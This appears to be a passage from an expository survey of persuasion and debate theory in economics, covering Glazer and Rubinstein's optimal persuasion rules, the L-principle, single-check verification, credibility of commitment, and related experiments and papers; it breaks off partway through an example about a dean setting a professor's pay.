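The students may have assumed that education tends to develop similarly in neighboring countries. Evidence from Manila would then suggest that Bangkok was an exception in its region, making Manila a better answer on the merits. To avoid this problem, Glazer and Rubinstein asked another 58 students about two television channels. An expert has written five reports, each naming the better channel on one weekday. The opponent cites Tuesday's report, and the student can reply with either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69 percent chose Wednesday. If the students had chosen at random, a majority this large for either day would occur less than 1 percent of the time.

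The expository note adds a similar question about a band. Your friend Michael praises the musician on the far left, and you can criticize either the second musician from the left or the fourth. About 66 percent of the students chose the second. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that criticizing the fourth would sound like admitting that the second and third were good.

The television question makes correlation a less likely explanation, though some students could still have imagined that channels schedule similar programs on consecutive days. A simpler explanation is that a nearby reply may sound more like an answer to what the opponent said. The surveys asked students which argument they would use, not what a listener should conclude about the evidence left out. Glazer and Rubinstein say that it would take more experiments to establish the effect.

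Laboratory experiments on disclosure give mixed support to the idea that judges notice what is missing. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied informed senders who select verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver, and the results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavorable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. The senders expected receivers to be more suspicious of omissions, but receivers did not become more skeptical. Neither experiment was a debate, but the second suggests that a person choosing an argument may expect the listener to draw inferences that the listener never makes. This is a reason for caution about surveys that ask only the person arguing.

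### Implied meaning without cooperation

Pragmatics is the study of how people communicate more than their words literally mean. If you ask a friend whether she enjoyed both films and she answers, "I enjoyed the first one", you will probably conclude that she did not enjoy the second. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences with his cooperative principle. Listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful and work out what she must mean if she is.

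Glazer and Rubinstein argue that this principle makes no sense in a debate, where the speaker may be trying to manipulate the listener. But the listener can still infer more from an argument than its literal content. The friend would have mentioned the second film because she wanted to be helpful, while a debater would have used the stronger reply because he wanted to win. The listener can learn from either omission if he knows what the speaker was trying to do and what else the speaker could have said.

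Glazer and Rubinstein treat the rules of interpretation as instincts that the listener already has, rather than assuming that she calculates the best persuasion rule before a debate. They ask what rules a fictitious designer would choose to minimize her mistakes. A habit that looks like a fallacy, such as giving more weight to Manila than to Brussels, might then be part of a sensible way of dealing with limited time. This shows that such a habit could be useful, but not that people acquired it for that reason or that their actual habits come close to the best rule.

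### Rules that people can put into words

Nobody seems to use the best five-aspect rule in real debates. Glazer and Rubinstein think this is because people need rules they can state in ordinary language. A computer program could easily follow an arbitrary table of replies, but a person would find it hard to explain why Cairo counts as a reply to Brussels but Mexico City does not.

For the five capitals, the most obvious distinction is between the Far East, with Bangkok and Manila, and everywhere else. If the rule can refer only to these two groups and not to individual cities, the best rule requires debater 2 to answer with a city from the same group as debater 1's. Debater 1 then wins only if he has every city in one of the groups. This rule makes seven mistakes. Debater 1 wrongly wins when he has just the two Far East cities, and wrongly loses in the six states where he has one Far East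 city and two of the other three.

The same two categories work much better with a single speaker. If the judge asks him for two cities from the same group, she makes only four mistakes. This is the best one-speaker rule from the previous section, and it is easy to put into words. Letting an opponent reply therefore no longer helps when the judge has to describe her rule in these terms.

In their expository note, Glazer and Rubinstein work out the best reply rules for several other vocabularies. The aspects are now facts about five people.

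| What the rule can refer to | A best rule for debater 2's reply | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Three men and two women | Answer with someone of the same sex | 7 |
| Two couples and one single person | Answer a married person with the spouse | 6 |
| Neighbors in a line | Answer with a neighbor | 5 |
| A ranking of the five | Answer with someone ranked higher | 10 |

In the second case, debater 1 must open with a married person. The ranking does worst because only the top-ranked person has nobody above him. The result therefore depends only on whose side that person is on, since debater 1 can win by opening with him and debater 2 can use him to answer any opening. A ranking is ideal in Fishman and Hagerty's one-speaker model, but here it gains nothing from the opponent's reply.

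The neighbor rule is closest to the students' answers about the television channels and the band. It leads to five mistakes, the same number as when a single speaker must show two neighbors in a line. So even if people interpret distant replies as admissions, this habit would not give the judge the full benefit of a sequential debate.

### When a proposal nobody supports decides the debate

Arguments can also have surprising force when nobody is making inferences about hidden evidence. Spiegler (2000), in *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias in Multi-Issue Decision Problems*, gives the example of a politician who wants to reform both the capital income tax and the inheritance tax. She argues that the reform would make the tax system efficient. Her opponent replies that changing the inheritance tax alone would achieve this, so such a drastic reform is unnecessary. But he wants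 to keep both taxes as they are. His reply should count against his own position too, since it shows that some change would be an improvement. Yet people tend to hear it as an argument for the status quo.

In Spiegler's model, arguments are examples. An example of an efficient system that changes only the inheritance tax counts equally against changing both taxes and against changing neither. The outcome depends on the kinds of arguments that exist for and against each position. Ties go to the status quo. Spiegler also assumes that a side that would win a separate debate on each tax must win the combined debate.

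Now suppose that changing the capital tax alone would also be efficient. In a separate debate on the capital tax, each side can point to an efficient system that fits its view, so the status quo wins the tie. The same happens with the inheritance tax, so the status quo must win the combined debate.

But in the combined debate, the second small reform adds no new kind of argument. The full reform still has efficiency in its favor, and each side still faces at least one efficient alternative. The status quo must therefore also win in the original case, where only one small reform was efficient. Spiegler proves more generally that the outcome of the combined debate depends only on the arguments against the two positions.

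Spiegler (2006), in *Argumentation in Multi-issue Debates*, later separated the rule for which arguments each side may use from the rule for how strong those arguments are and who wins. The tax example shows why the first rule matters. To win both separate debates, the defender of the status quo uses the inheritance-only reform to argue against changing the capital tax, and the capital-only reform to argue against changing the inheritance tax. He therefore relies on each reform in one debate and argues against it in the other. Spiegler thinks this would seem illegitimate in everyday debates, though it appears acceptable in adversarial legal proceedings. If the rules forbid it, the small reform no longer has to affect the outcome, which can depend solely on the arguments for each side's actual proposal.

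## One speaker and a judge who can check a single fact

In the five-aspect debates, nobody could lie, and the debaters chose which facts the judge saw. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, a single speaker may say whatever he likes, and the judge then chooses at most one aspect to check. Besides the job applicant, Glazer and Rubinstein give the example of a lawyer who claims that the two witnesses against his client contradict each other. The judge wants to release the suspect only if they do, but she has time to question only one of them.

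The judge either accepts the speaker's request or rejects it. A speaker is deserving if she would accept his request knowing both aspects, and undeserving if she would not. Both kinds of speaker want her to accept. She can punish a lie only by rejecting the request, so an undeserving speaker risks nothing by claiming to be deserving. What a speaker says can still help her, because it can determine which aspect she checks and what she must find there to accept.

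Under a deterministic rule, the judge sets a standard for each aspect and accepts any speaker who can point her to an aspect that meets its standard. An employer who does this is in effect asking for one good reference. Under a randomized rule, the judge asks about both aspects and then picks one at random to check. In the simplest version, whenever the speaker describes himself as deserving, she tosses a fair coin to choose which aspect to check and accepts him if it is as he described.

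### The L-principle

Take the employer who can make one call and wants to hire only a worker who did well in both jobs. Suppose the good-good worker makes whatever claim gives him the best chance. The employer's response may be partly random, but it has to end in one of four ways:

| What she does with the good-good worker | Where this leads to a mistake |
|---|---|
| Rejects him | With the good-good worker himself |
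| Hires him after a report on the first job | With a good-bad worker who makes the same claim |
| Hires him after a report on the second job | With a bad-good worker who makes the same claim |
| Hires him without calling anyone | With both of these undeserving workers |

In every outcome, the judge makes a mistake with at least one of the good-good, good-bad and bad-good workers, so the probabilities of a mistake with each of them add up to at least 1. If an undeserving worker has an even better claim available, the total only rises.

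The same reasoning applies to any deserving type and two undeserving types, if one undeserving type shares the deserving type's first aspect and the other shares its second. The deserving type's chance of acceptance cannot exceed the sum of the two undeserving types' chances. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle because, on a grid with one aspect along each side, the three types form an L with the deserving type at the corner.

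So in the hiring example with four states, the employer makes at least one mistake however she questions the worker, and she does equally well by hiring nobody. She made no mistakes with the same single call when a rival could answer the worker and direct her to a bad job.

### Two values that must add up to 1

Listening to the speaker helps more when the aspects can take many values. Suppose each aspect has a value between 0 and 1, all pairs of values are equally likely, and the speaker is deserving if the two values add up to at least 1. A judge who ignores what he says does best by checking one aspect and accepting if its value is at least 1/2. She wrongly accepts with probability 1/8 and wrongly rejects with probability 1/8, so her chance of a mistake is 1/4.

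She does better if she lets the speaker choose the aspect and demands a value of at least 2/3. She then wrongly accepts a speaker who has 2/3 or more on one aspect but too little on the other, and rejects a deserving speaker who falls short of 2/3 on both. On the square of possible values, these mistakes fill three right triangles whose short sides are 1/3 long. Each has an area of 1/18, so her chance of a mistake is 1/6.

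The standard has to be higher than 1/2 because the speaker shows his better value. Some speakers have exactly 2/3 on one aspect and less on the other. Their lower value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2/3, and they are deserving if it is at least 1/3, so half of them are deserving. The judge therefore has no reason to move the standard from 2/3 in either direction. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a similar condition holds for every best fixed demand. A value should persuade the judge only if at least half of the speakers who have to rely on it are deserving.

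The L-principle implies that no rule can bring the judge's chance of a mistake below 1/6. If a deserving speaker's values are both below 2/3, lowering either one by 1/3 makes him undeserving, so he and the two altered types form an L. The deserving speakers of this kind fill a triangle, and their altered types fill two more triangles of the same size. Together, the three triangles must contribute at least 1/18 to the chance of a mistake. Glazer and Rubinstein find two more sets of three triangles that overlap neither with these nor with each other, so the total is at least 3/18, or 1/6.

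Random checking therefore cannot improve on the fixed demand here, and choosing which value to check by coin toss is worse. An undeserving speaker can report one value truthfully, exaggerate the other, and win half the time. Half of all speakers are undeserving, so the judge's chance of a mistake is 1/4, the same as if she had ignored what they said.

### Finding the best rule in general

With a finite number of types, the L-principle leads directly to the best rule. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of type *x*, and κ(*x*) the chance of a mistake with that type. Glazer and Rubinstein then solve this problem:

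Minimize the sum of *p*(*x*)κ(*x*) over all types, subject to κ(*x*) + κ(*y*) + κ(*z*) ≥ 1 for every L formed by types *x*, *y* and *z*, and κ(*x*) ≥ 0 for every type.

This is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem in which the quantity to minimize and the constraints are all weighted sums. If some mistakes are worse than others, the judge can multiply each *p*(*x*) by a number that measures how bad a mistake about type *x* is.

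Every persuasion rule satisfies the constraints, but some numbers that satisfy them do not correspond to any rule. For example, the judge cannot always accept one deserving type while always rejecting two other deserving types that each share an aspect with it, because at least one of the two could sometimes succeed by imitating the first.

The best solution is nevertheless always achievable. We can give each value of each aspect a credit, which is the smallest mistake probability that the solution assigns to any undeserving type with that value, or 1 if there is no such type. When the speaker claims to be deserving, the judge checks each aspect with a probability no higher than the credit of the value he claims for it. Within those limits, she makes the total probability of a check as high as possible, up to 1. With any remaining probability, she rejects him without checking. If she checks,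 she accepts him only if that part of his claim is true.

An undeserving speaker has to lie about at least one aspect. If he lies about only one, he succeeds when the judge checks the other, which happens with probability at most the credit of the value he reported truthfully. This credit is no higher than the mistake probability the solution allows for him. An honest deserving speaker succeeds with probability equal to the sum of his two credits, capped at 1. The constraints ensure that these credits and his own mistake probability add up to at least 1, so the judge rejects him no more often than the solution allows. The rule therefore makes no more mistakes than the solution, and it can't make fewer, because every rule satisfies the constraints.

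So the judge can ask for a full account, reject anyone who admits to being undeserving, and use her one check only to confirm part of what the others say. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that she would be willing to follow such a rule even if she weren't bound to it. Listening helps her because a deserving speaker benefits from the sum of his two credits, while an undeserving one benefits only from the larger.

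When all types are equally likely, the best rule can sometimes be found by hand. Suppose each of two aspects has a value from 1 to 5, and the speaker is deserving if the total is at least 7. If the judge accepts any speaker who shows her an aspect with a value of 5, she makes five mistakes among the 25 types, wrongly rejecting (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4) and wrongly accepting (1, 5) and (5, 1). Glazer and Rubinstein find five L's that have no types in common. Each must contain at least one mistake, so no rule can make fewer than five.

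### When to toss a coin

A fixed demand gives each value a credit of 0 or 1, while the coin toss gives each a credit of 1/2. The lawyer's case shows how much the coin can help. Suppose each testimony can take *I* values, all pairs are equally likely, and the judge wants to release the suspect if the two testimonies differ. She then learns almost nothing from either testimony alone.

With the coin toss, the lawyer has to describe both testimonies before he knows which witness the judge will question. If the testimonies differ, he tells the truth and wins. If they match, he has to lie about one of them, and the judge catches him half the time. There are *I* matching pairs, so she makes *I*/2 mistakes.

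With a fixed demand, the judge might ask for a testimony with any value other than 1. She then wrongly releases the suspect in every matching pair except (1, 1), which makes *I* − 1 mistakes. No fixed demand does better. If she correctly rejects the matching pair (*i*, *i*), the L-principle forces a mistake on either (*j*, *j*) or (*i*, *j*) for every other value *j*, so she makes at least *I* − 1 mistakes. With ten possible values, she would make ten mistakes in 100 pairs by releasing everyone, nine with the best fixed demand and five with the coin toss.

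No other random rule can beat the coin toss either. For any two different values *i* and *j*, the pairs (*i*, *j*), (*i*, *i*) and (*j*, *j*) form an L. There are *I*(*I* − 1)/2 such L's, and each pair belongs to at most *I* − 1 of them, so satisfying them all takes at least *I*/2 mistakes.

The speaker may prefer a coin toss to a fixed demand even when the judge has no preference. In an example from Glazer and Rubinstein, there are two values from 1 to 5, and the speaker is deserving if their sum is 6, 8 or 10. The judge makes eight mistakes whether she tosses a coin or asks for a 5, but the speaker wins with probability 17/25 under the coin toss and only 9/25 under the fixed demand.

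Randomness does not help in the uniform example, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove the same for a class of problems. They assume that all pairs of values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and that the problem is monotonic, which means that a higher value never makes a deserving speaker undeserving. They also assume that the set of undeserving types is convex, which means that any type on a straight line between two undeserving types is also undeserving. Under these conditions, the judge does best by setting a minimum value for each aspect and accepting anyone who can meet at least one of the minimums.

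Convexity matters because it lets a high value on one aspect make up for a low value on the other. Suppose instead that an employer rates two references from 1 to 5 and wants to reject anyone who has a 1 on either or a 2 on both. Higher ratings are still better, but the types (1, 5) and (5, 1) are undeserving while (3, 3), halfway between them, is deserving. If the employer asks for one good reference, a worker with ratings of 1 and 5 will show the 5. The coin toss makes 4.5 mistakes among the 25 types, while every fixed demand makes at least five.

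### Why one fair coin is enough

With two aspects, the judge never needs a random device more complicated than a fair coin. The mathematician Noga Alon proved the underlying result, and the credits offer a simple explanation. In a best solution, an undeserving type's mistake probability is the larger of his two credits. A deserving type's mistake probability is the amount by which the sum of his two credits falls short of 1, or zero if the sum is at least 1.

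Suppose some credits in a best solution equal a number *c* that is not 0, 1/2 or 1. Raise all of these by a tiny amount, and lower all credits equal to 1 − *c* by the same amount. Credits that were equal stay equal, and credits that added up to 1 still do. The judge's total chance of a mistake therefore changes at a constant rate until a moving credit equals a fixed credit or the two add up to 1. That rate must be zero, because otherwise moving the credits one way or the other would lower the total, and a best solution cannot be improved. The judge can therefore keep moving these credits until one of those things happens or they become 0, 1/2 or 1. Credits linked in this way move together from then on, and repeating the process eventually leaves only credits of 0, 1/2 and 1.

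Sometimes the judge has to decide a deserving speaker's case by a coin toss. Glazer and Rubinstein's paper includes an example with 56 types in which every best rule gives at least one deserving type only an even chance of being accepted. They at first suspected that there would always be a best rule that either accepts or rejects each deserving type with certainty, but Alon proved them wrong.

### At most one mistake in three

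With two aspects, the best rule is wrong with probability at most 1/3, however likely each type is. Let δ be the probability that the speaker is deserving. If the judge rejects everyone, she is wrong with probability δ. If she tosses a coin to choose which aspect to check, she always accepts an honest deserving speaker and wrongly accepts an undeserving one at most half the time, so she is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. She can therefore keep the probability of error to at most 1/3 by rejecting everyone when δ is at most 1/3 and tossing the coin when it is higher. A judge who cannot check anything may be wrong half the time.

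The worst case can occur. Suppose a lawyer wants to show that two testimonies match, and each can take three equally likely values. Three of the nine pairs match, so the judge makes three mistakes if she rejects everyone. She also makes three on average if she tosses a coin to choose which testimony to check, because each of the six undeserving types is accepted half the time. The nine pairs divide into three L's with no pair in common, so no rule makes fewer than three mistakes. With more than three possible values, rejecting everyone is still optimal, but the coin toss becomes worse because more undeserving types can imitate each matching pair.

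### More aspects and other kinds of evidence

A third aspect can make random checking useful even when the speaker only has to show that his average is high enough. Suppose each of three aspects is good or bad, and the speaker is deserving if at least two are good. Under Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule, the judge asks him to name two aspects, checks one at random, and accepts if it is good. Only the three types with a single good aspect can fool her, each half the time, so she makes 1.5 mistakes on average among the eight types. Any rule without random checking leads to at least two.

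Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, find similar behavior between a seller and a buyer who does not commit in advance. The seller knows which of a product's attributes are good, and the buyer can check one. The seller names the *k* best attributes, and the buyer checks one of them at random and buys if it is good. A product with one good attribute sells with probability 1/*k*, and a product with at least *k* good attributes always sells. With three attributes and *k* equal to 2, this is the rule just described.

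If the buyer could check nothing, the seller's talk could not influence the decision, because the seller would always make whichever claim was most likely to lead to a sale. When the buyer can check an attribute, talk matters because it steers the buyer toward the product's better attributes. Ball and Gao prove that the chance of a sale cannot rise more than in proportion to the number of good attributes. This limit, like the L-principle, holds because worse types can imitate better ones. They also show that the buyer will follow this strategy only within a range of prices that rises as *k* increases.

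*Persuasion and dynamic communication* (Sher, 2014) allows any kind of evidence. Each type of speaker has a set of proofs but can present only one, and the judge may ask for a particular proof after hearing his claim. The L-principle no longer captures all the constraints, but the judge can still find the best rule with a larger linear programme that also determines how often she should ask for each proof. Adding a whole-number constraint to this programme gives the best rule for Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 model, in which the speaker presents one proof without first making a claim.

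The two cases show that questions help the judge only if the speaker cannot predict them. If he knows which question is coming, he can present the answer at the start. Sher also finds that the judge does not need randomness under a condition called foresight. It requires every deserving speaker to have one proof that is hardest to fake, meaning that any undeserving speaker who can produce it can also produce all the deserving speaker's other proofs. The good-good worker has no such proof, for the same reason that his evidence is not normal. Foresight isn't necessary, because the uniform example also lacks it and a fixed demand is still best there.

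### Learning everything from one test

So far the judge has had only two possible decisions. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, ask what she can learn if the speaker wants to make the best possible impression. In their main example, an IT firm interviews a programmer whose math and coding skills each have a value between 0 and 1. He wants the firm to think the sum is high, perhaps because his salary depends on the firm's estimate. The firm has time to test only one of the two skills.

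If the firm chooses the test, it learns only the skill it tests. If the candidate chooses, he picks his stronger skill, so the firm also learns that the other one is lower. But the firm can learn both skills exactly if it asks him what share of his total skill is in math, then gives him the math test with that probability and the coding test the rest of the time. A candidate with 0.6 in math and 0.3 in coding would report a share of 2/3. If he then scores 0.6 in math, the firm can infer that he has 0.3 in coding, and vice versa.

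Suppose he reports a share of 1/2 instead. Half the time he takes the math test, scores 0.6, and the firm concludes that his total is 1.2. The other half he takes the coding test, scores 0.3, and the firm concludes that his total is 0.6. The average is 0.9, his true total, so he gains nothing by lying. Any report that raises the firm's estimate after one test also makes that test less likely. If his skills are *x* and *y* and he reports a share *p* between 0 and 1, the firm's average estimate is *p* × (*x*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) × (*y*/(1 − *p*)) = *x* + *y*.

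This result fits with the L-principle. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the candidate's payoff if the firm believes his skills are *x* and *y*, with *V*(0, 0) set to zero. With two skills, Carroll and Egorov prove that the firm can learn both exactly when *V*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *V*(*x*, 0) + *V*(0, *y*) for every *x* and *y*. The L-principle places the same limit on chances of acceptance, because someone with one skill can imitate someone with both. A salary proportional to total skill meets the condition, but a job that goes only to candidates who are good at both does not, because the left side is 1 for such a candidate and both terms on the right are 0.

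More generally, the firm can learn everything when the skills are substitutes, meaning that improving one never makes an improvement in the other more valuable. For example, if the salary depends only on the better skill, the firm can test whichever one the candidate says is better. It cannot learn everything if the salary depends only on the worse skill. It would have to test math every time to stop someone who can only code from claiming to be good at both, and coding every time to stop someone who only knows math, but it can test only one skill per candidate.

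The firm needs to know how its beliefs affect the candidate's payoff, but not how likely different combinations of skills are. The method also works if the candidate dislikes risk, because honesty gives him a certain payoff and lying gives him a risky one. An honest candidate who slightly misjudges himself loses everything if the firm asks for exact skill levels and assumes the worst when a test contradicts them. If the firm instead asks for shares and infers the rest from the test, a small misjudgment usually leads to only a small error. Carroll and Egorov leave open how much the firm can learn when it can't learn everything.

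### How people use a single check

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested the yes-or-no model with 540 students at the University of Nottingham. Each speaker saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a judge what they were. The judge could not commit to a rule in advance. In one version, she wanted to accept speakers whose cards added up to at least 11. The best rule is to accept anyone with a card of 7 or higher, which gives the wrong decision for 15 of the 81 possible hands.

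Some judges saw neither card, some chose one card to check, and some saw a card that the speaker chose. Judges earned significantly more when they saw a card, but who chose the card made no significant difference. This matches the theory, in which the best rule gives the judge the same payoff whoever chooses the card.

An earlier edition of *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) gives more detail about the version with a threshold of 11. When the judge chose which card to check, speakers reported 92 percent of good hands truthfully but only 19 percent of bad ones. Those with a bad hand and a high card usually exaggerated the lower card. Even so, judges who were told the hand was good checked the card claimed to be higher only about 65 percent of the time. When speakers chose the card instead, they revealed their higher one 96 percent of the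 time.

The judges' behavior resembled random auditing. They rejected 95 percent of the speakers they caught in a lie and usually accepted those whose claim matched the card. Checking the lower claim helped, because it exposed many exaggerations, but the judges still earned less than they would have with the best rule. They would have done better to check the higher claim and accept only if the speaker claimed a good hand and the card matched his claim and was at least 7. Burdea and colleagues found that this strategy was close to the best response to the speakers they observed, partly because it rejected speakers who admitted to a bad hand.

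## Whether the judge must be bound to the rule in advance

The best rules described so far assume that the judge follows the rule she announced. But once she has heard the arguments, she can work out what they reveal and may prefer a different decision from the one the rule requires. If the parties expect her to break the rule, they will argue differently, and the counts of mistakes no longer hold.

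The employer who promised to hire any worker with one good report had a reason to break her promise, but the promise was also a poor rule. It led to two mistakes, while hiring nobody would have led to one. In many of Glazer and Rubinstein's models, a judge whose rule makes as few mistakes as possible has no reason to break it.

This is not obvious. A judge who would want to change her decision after some argument could write that change into the rule beforehand, but the parties would then adapt their arguments to the new rule, and she might end up worse off.

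### The five-aspect debate without a promise

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein also model the sequential debate as a three-player game. The debaters speak in turn, and the judge then picks the side she thinks is more likely to deserve to win. The three-mistake rule is credible if it is part of a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best response to the others' plans at every point in the game, given beliefs that fit those plans.

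The rule passes this test if the debaters choose among equally good arguments as follows. Debater 1 opens with the lowest-numbered aspect that debater 2 cannot beat. If every opening loses, he shows the lowest-numbered aspect in his favor. Debater 2 gives his lowest-numbered winning reply or, if he has none, shows the lowest-numbered aspect in his favor.

Suppose debater 1 shows 1 and debater 2 wins under the rule by answering with 2. Debater 1 would have opened differently if another opening could have won, so only five states are possible. He deserves to win in only one of them, {1, 3, 5}. The judge therefore puts the probability that he deserves to win at 20 percent and is willing to rule against him, as the rule requires.

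Only three exchanges leave her in any doubt, and each accounts for one of the rule's three mistakes:

| Debater 1 shows | Debater 2 shows | Possible states | Chance that debater 1 should win | Winner under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5}, {1, 3, 5} | 1/5 | debater 2 |
| 1 | 3 | {1, 2}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5}, {1, 2, 4, 5} | 3/4 | debater 1 |
| 3 | 1 | {3, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {3, 4, 5} | 2/3 | debater 1 |

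Some exchanges never occur if both debaters follow these plans, such as debater 1 arguing aspect 3 and debater 2 answering with aspect 5. The rule awards this exchange to debater 1. Glazer and Rubinstein support this decision by having the judge believe that aspects 1, 2 and 3 all favor debater 1. This belief is odd, because a debater favored by aspects 1 and 2 would have opened with 1. But sequential equilibrium puts few limits on what a player may believe after a move that should not have happened.

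The same game has other equilibria, including one that Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural. Debater 1 shows the lowest-numbered aspect that favors him. Debater 2 answers with the next aspect that favors debater 2, or with his lowest-numbered aspect if no later one does. The judge assumes that any aspect a debater skipped favors the other side. If debater 1 shows aspect 2 and debater 2 shows aspect 4, she infers that aspect 1 favors debater 2 and aspect 3 favors debater 1. She then decides for the debater favored by more of the aspects she knows about, or for debater 1 if there is a tie.

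Debater 1 now wins whenever he has aspect 1, because debater 2's best answer is aspect 2, which only ties. Without aspect 1, he wins only if he has both 2 and 3, or all of 3, 4 and 5. He therefore wins wrongly in {1}, in the four states where he has aspect 1 and one other, and in {2, 3}. He loses wrongly in {2, 4, 5}. There are seven mistakes in total, even though everyone draws correct conclusions from what the others do.

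A credible rule is one the judge could follow without promising to, but the parties may settle on a worse rule. Announcing the three-mistake rule and sticking to it would still help her, because the debaters would then know which equilibrium to play.

### How an undeserving speaker divides his lies

When the judge can check one of a single speaker's two claims, the linear programme used to find her best rule also shows why she would keep to it. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein construct a strategy for the speaker from the programme's dual, a second programme with the same best value.

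The dual assigns a weight to each L, which consists of a deserving type and two undeserving types who can each imitate him by lying about one aspect. The weights of all the L's that contain a given type can add up to at most that type's probability. The dual maximizes the total weight within that limit.

In the resulting strategy, a deserving speaker tells the truth. An undeserving speaker of type *x* picks each L that contains him with probability equal to that L's weight divided by *p*(*x*), and claims to be the deserving type in the L he picked. With any remaining probability, he admits that he is undeserving.

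In the example where the lawyer wants to show that two testimonies differ, suppose each testimony can have three values and each of the nine pairs has probability 1/9. The dual gives a weight of 1/18 to each of three L's. The first contains (1, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the second contains (1, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the third contains (2, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If both testimonies are 1, the lawyer claims (1, 2) half the time and (1, 3) the other half.

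When the judge hears (1, 2), the claim is true with probability 1/2. The real pair is (1, 1) with probability 1/4 and (2, 2) with probability 1/4, so she gains nothing by checking one testimony rather than the other and is willing to toss the coin, as the rule requires. If the testimony she checks matches the claim, the probability that the whole claim is true rises to 2/3, and she is willing to release the suspect.

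The same reasoning works in general. The two kinds of liar behind a claim are equally likely, and neither is more likely than the honest speaker. If the rule sometimes rejects the honest speaker, all three are equally likely. The judge then has a one-in-three chance of a mistake whether she checks an aspect or rejects the speaker without checking, so she is willing to do either.

Glazer and Rubinstein do not think a rule must be credible to be plausible. A judge may keep her word for reasons outside the model, such as protecting her reputation. They also point out that the credibility test is weak, since it places no limits on her beliefs after a claim that the speaker should never make.

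### When the speaker chooses the evidence

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, the speaker makes one statement, which is hard evidence, and the judge then accepts or rejects his request. Her rule gives each statement a probability of acceptance, and the speaker picks the available statement most likely to be accepted.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that if the number of states is finite, some best rule involves no randomness. If a rule accepts some statements with probabilities between 0 and 1, the judge can eliminate the lowest of these probabilities without making more mistakes. If at least half of the speakers who can do no better than that probability are deserving, she can raise it to the next higher probability in her rule. Otherwise, she can lower it to 0. She can repeat this until no random responses are left.

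A coin toss like the one in the lawyer's case would not help here, because the speaker hands over the evidence himself, so the judge has no further claim to test.

The best rule can look arbitrary. Suppose a speaker knows three independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and wants to persuade a judge that at least two are above 1/2, but he can reveal only one. Under one best rule, the judge accepts his claim only if he shows that the first number is above 1/2. A first number of 0.9 is no more persuasive than 0.6, and a second number of 0.9 does not count. The judge is wrong a quarter of the time, and no rule has a lower error rate.

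The paper's example about credibility involves a television producer who wants a guest with strong views, whatever they are. The candidate is one of four types:

| Type | Probability | What he can say about his views | The producer wants to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0.2 | hawkish statement or nothing | invite him |
| Dove | 0.2 | dovish statement or nothing | invite him |
| Pretender | 0.3 | either statement or nothing | reject him |
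| Ignorant | 0.3 | nothing | reject him |

Suppose the producer is a face-value judge, who considers what a statement proves but ignores why the speaker chose it. A dovish statement rules out the hawk and the ignorant candidate but leaves only a 40 percent chance that the candidate is a real dove, so she rejects him. She treats hawkish statements the same way, so she invites nobody and is wrong with probability 0.4. She would do better to invite anyone who makes either statement, because she would then be wrong only about the pretender, with probability 0.3.

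After hearing a dovish statement, she would keep to this rule only if the pretender doesn't claim to be a dove too often. If he always claims to be one, the candidate is more likely to be a pretender than a dove, and she would abandon the rule. If he makes each statement half the time, the chance that the candidate is a real dove is 4/7, so she would keep to it. Glazer and Rubinstein call this equal split a knife-edge condition, but she would keep to the rule as long as he makes each statement between one third and two thirds of the time. He has no particular reason to do so, because both statements get him invited.

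Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with finitely many states, every optimal rule is credible in this sense. They compare statements to bridges across a river. Each type of person can use only some of them. The judge wants the deserving to cross and the undeserving to stay behind, but she has to open or close each bridge for everyone.

Suppose an open bridge carries more undeserving people than deserving ones. If some of the undeserving can also use another open bridge where the deserving are in the majority, they can move there and still get across. They may also do this through a chain of moves involving other bridges. If enough of them can move, no open bridge is left with an undeserving majority, and the judge has no reason to close any of them. If too few can move, the overloaded bridge and those its undeserving users can reach together carry more undeserving people than deserving ones.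 The judge could improve her rule by closing them all, so the rule was not optimal. A similar argument applies to closed bridges.

### Decisions with more than two options

The result can fail once the judge has a third option. Glazer and Rubinstein give an abstract example that can be restated as a hiring decision. A candidate prefers a senior post to a junior one, and a junior post to none. With probability 0.4 he is suited to the senior post but cannot prove it. With probability 0.6 he is suited to the junior post and has a certificate that proves it, which he can hide. The employer gains 1 if she gives him the right post, loses 1 if she gives him the wrong one, and gets 0 if she rejects him.

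Without random decisions, her best rule is to give the junior post to anyone who shows the certificate and reject everyone else. Candidates with a certificate then show it, and she earns 0.6 on average. But she then knows that anyone who shows no certificate belongs in the senior post, and she would rather give it to him than reject him. If candidates expect her to do that, those with a certificate will hide it. If she can't bind herself to the rule, she earns only 0.2 in equilibrium.

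*Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* (Sher, 2011) finds that both credibility and determinism depend on concavity rather than on having only two options. In each state, the judge's payoff must be a concave function of the speaker's, meaning that each further gain to the speaker adds less to the judge's payoff than the one before, or takes more away. This always holds with two options, because there is no second gain to compare with the first. It fails in the hiring example. For a candidate suited to the senior post, the employer's payoff falls from 0 to −1 if he gets the junior post instead of none, then rises to 1 if he gets the senior post.

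Concavity also explains why, in Lipman's example with 1,000 types, commitment helped with all-or-nothing scoring but not with squared distance.

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) study a judge who sets a reward for someone who always wants it to be higher and who can reveal all or part of his evidence. An earlier version of the paper (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015) gives the example of a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. With probability 0.5 the professor has no evidence and is worth 60. With probability 0.25 he has good news, such as an accepted paper, and is worth 90. Otherwise he has bad news and is worth 30.

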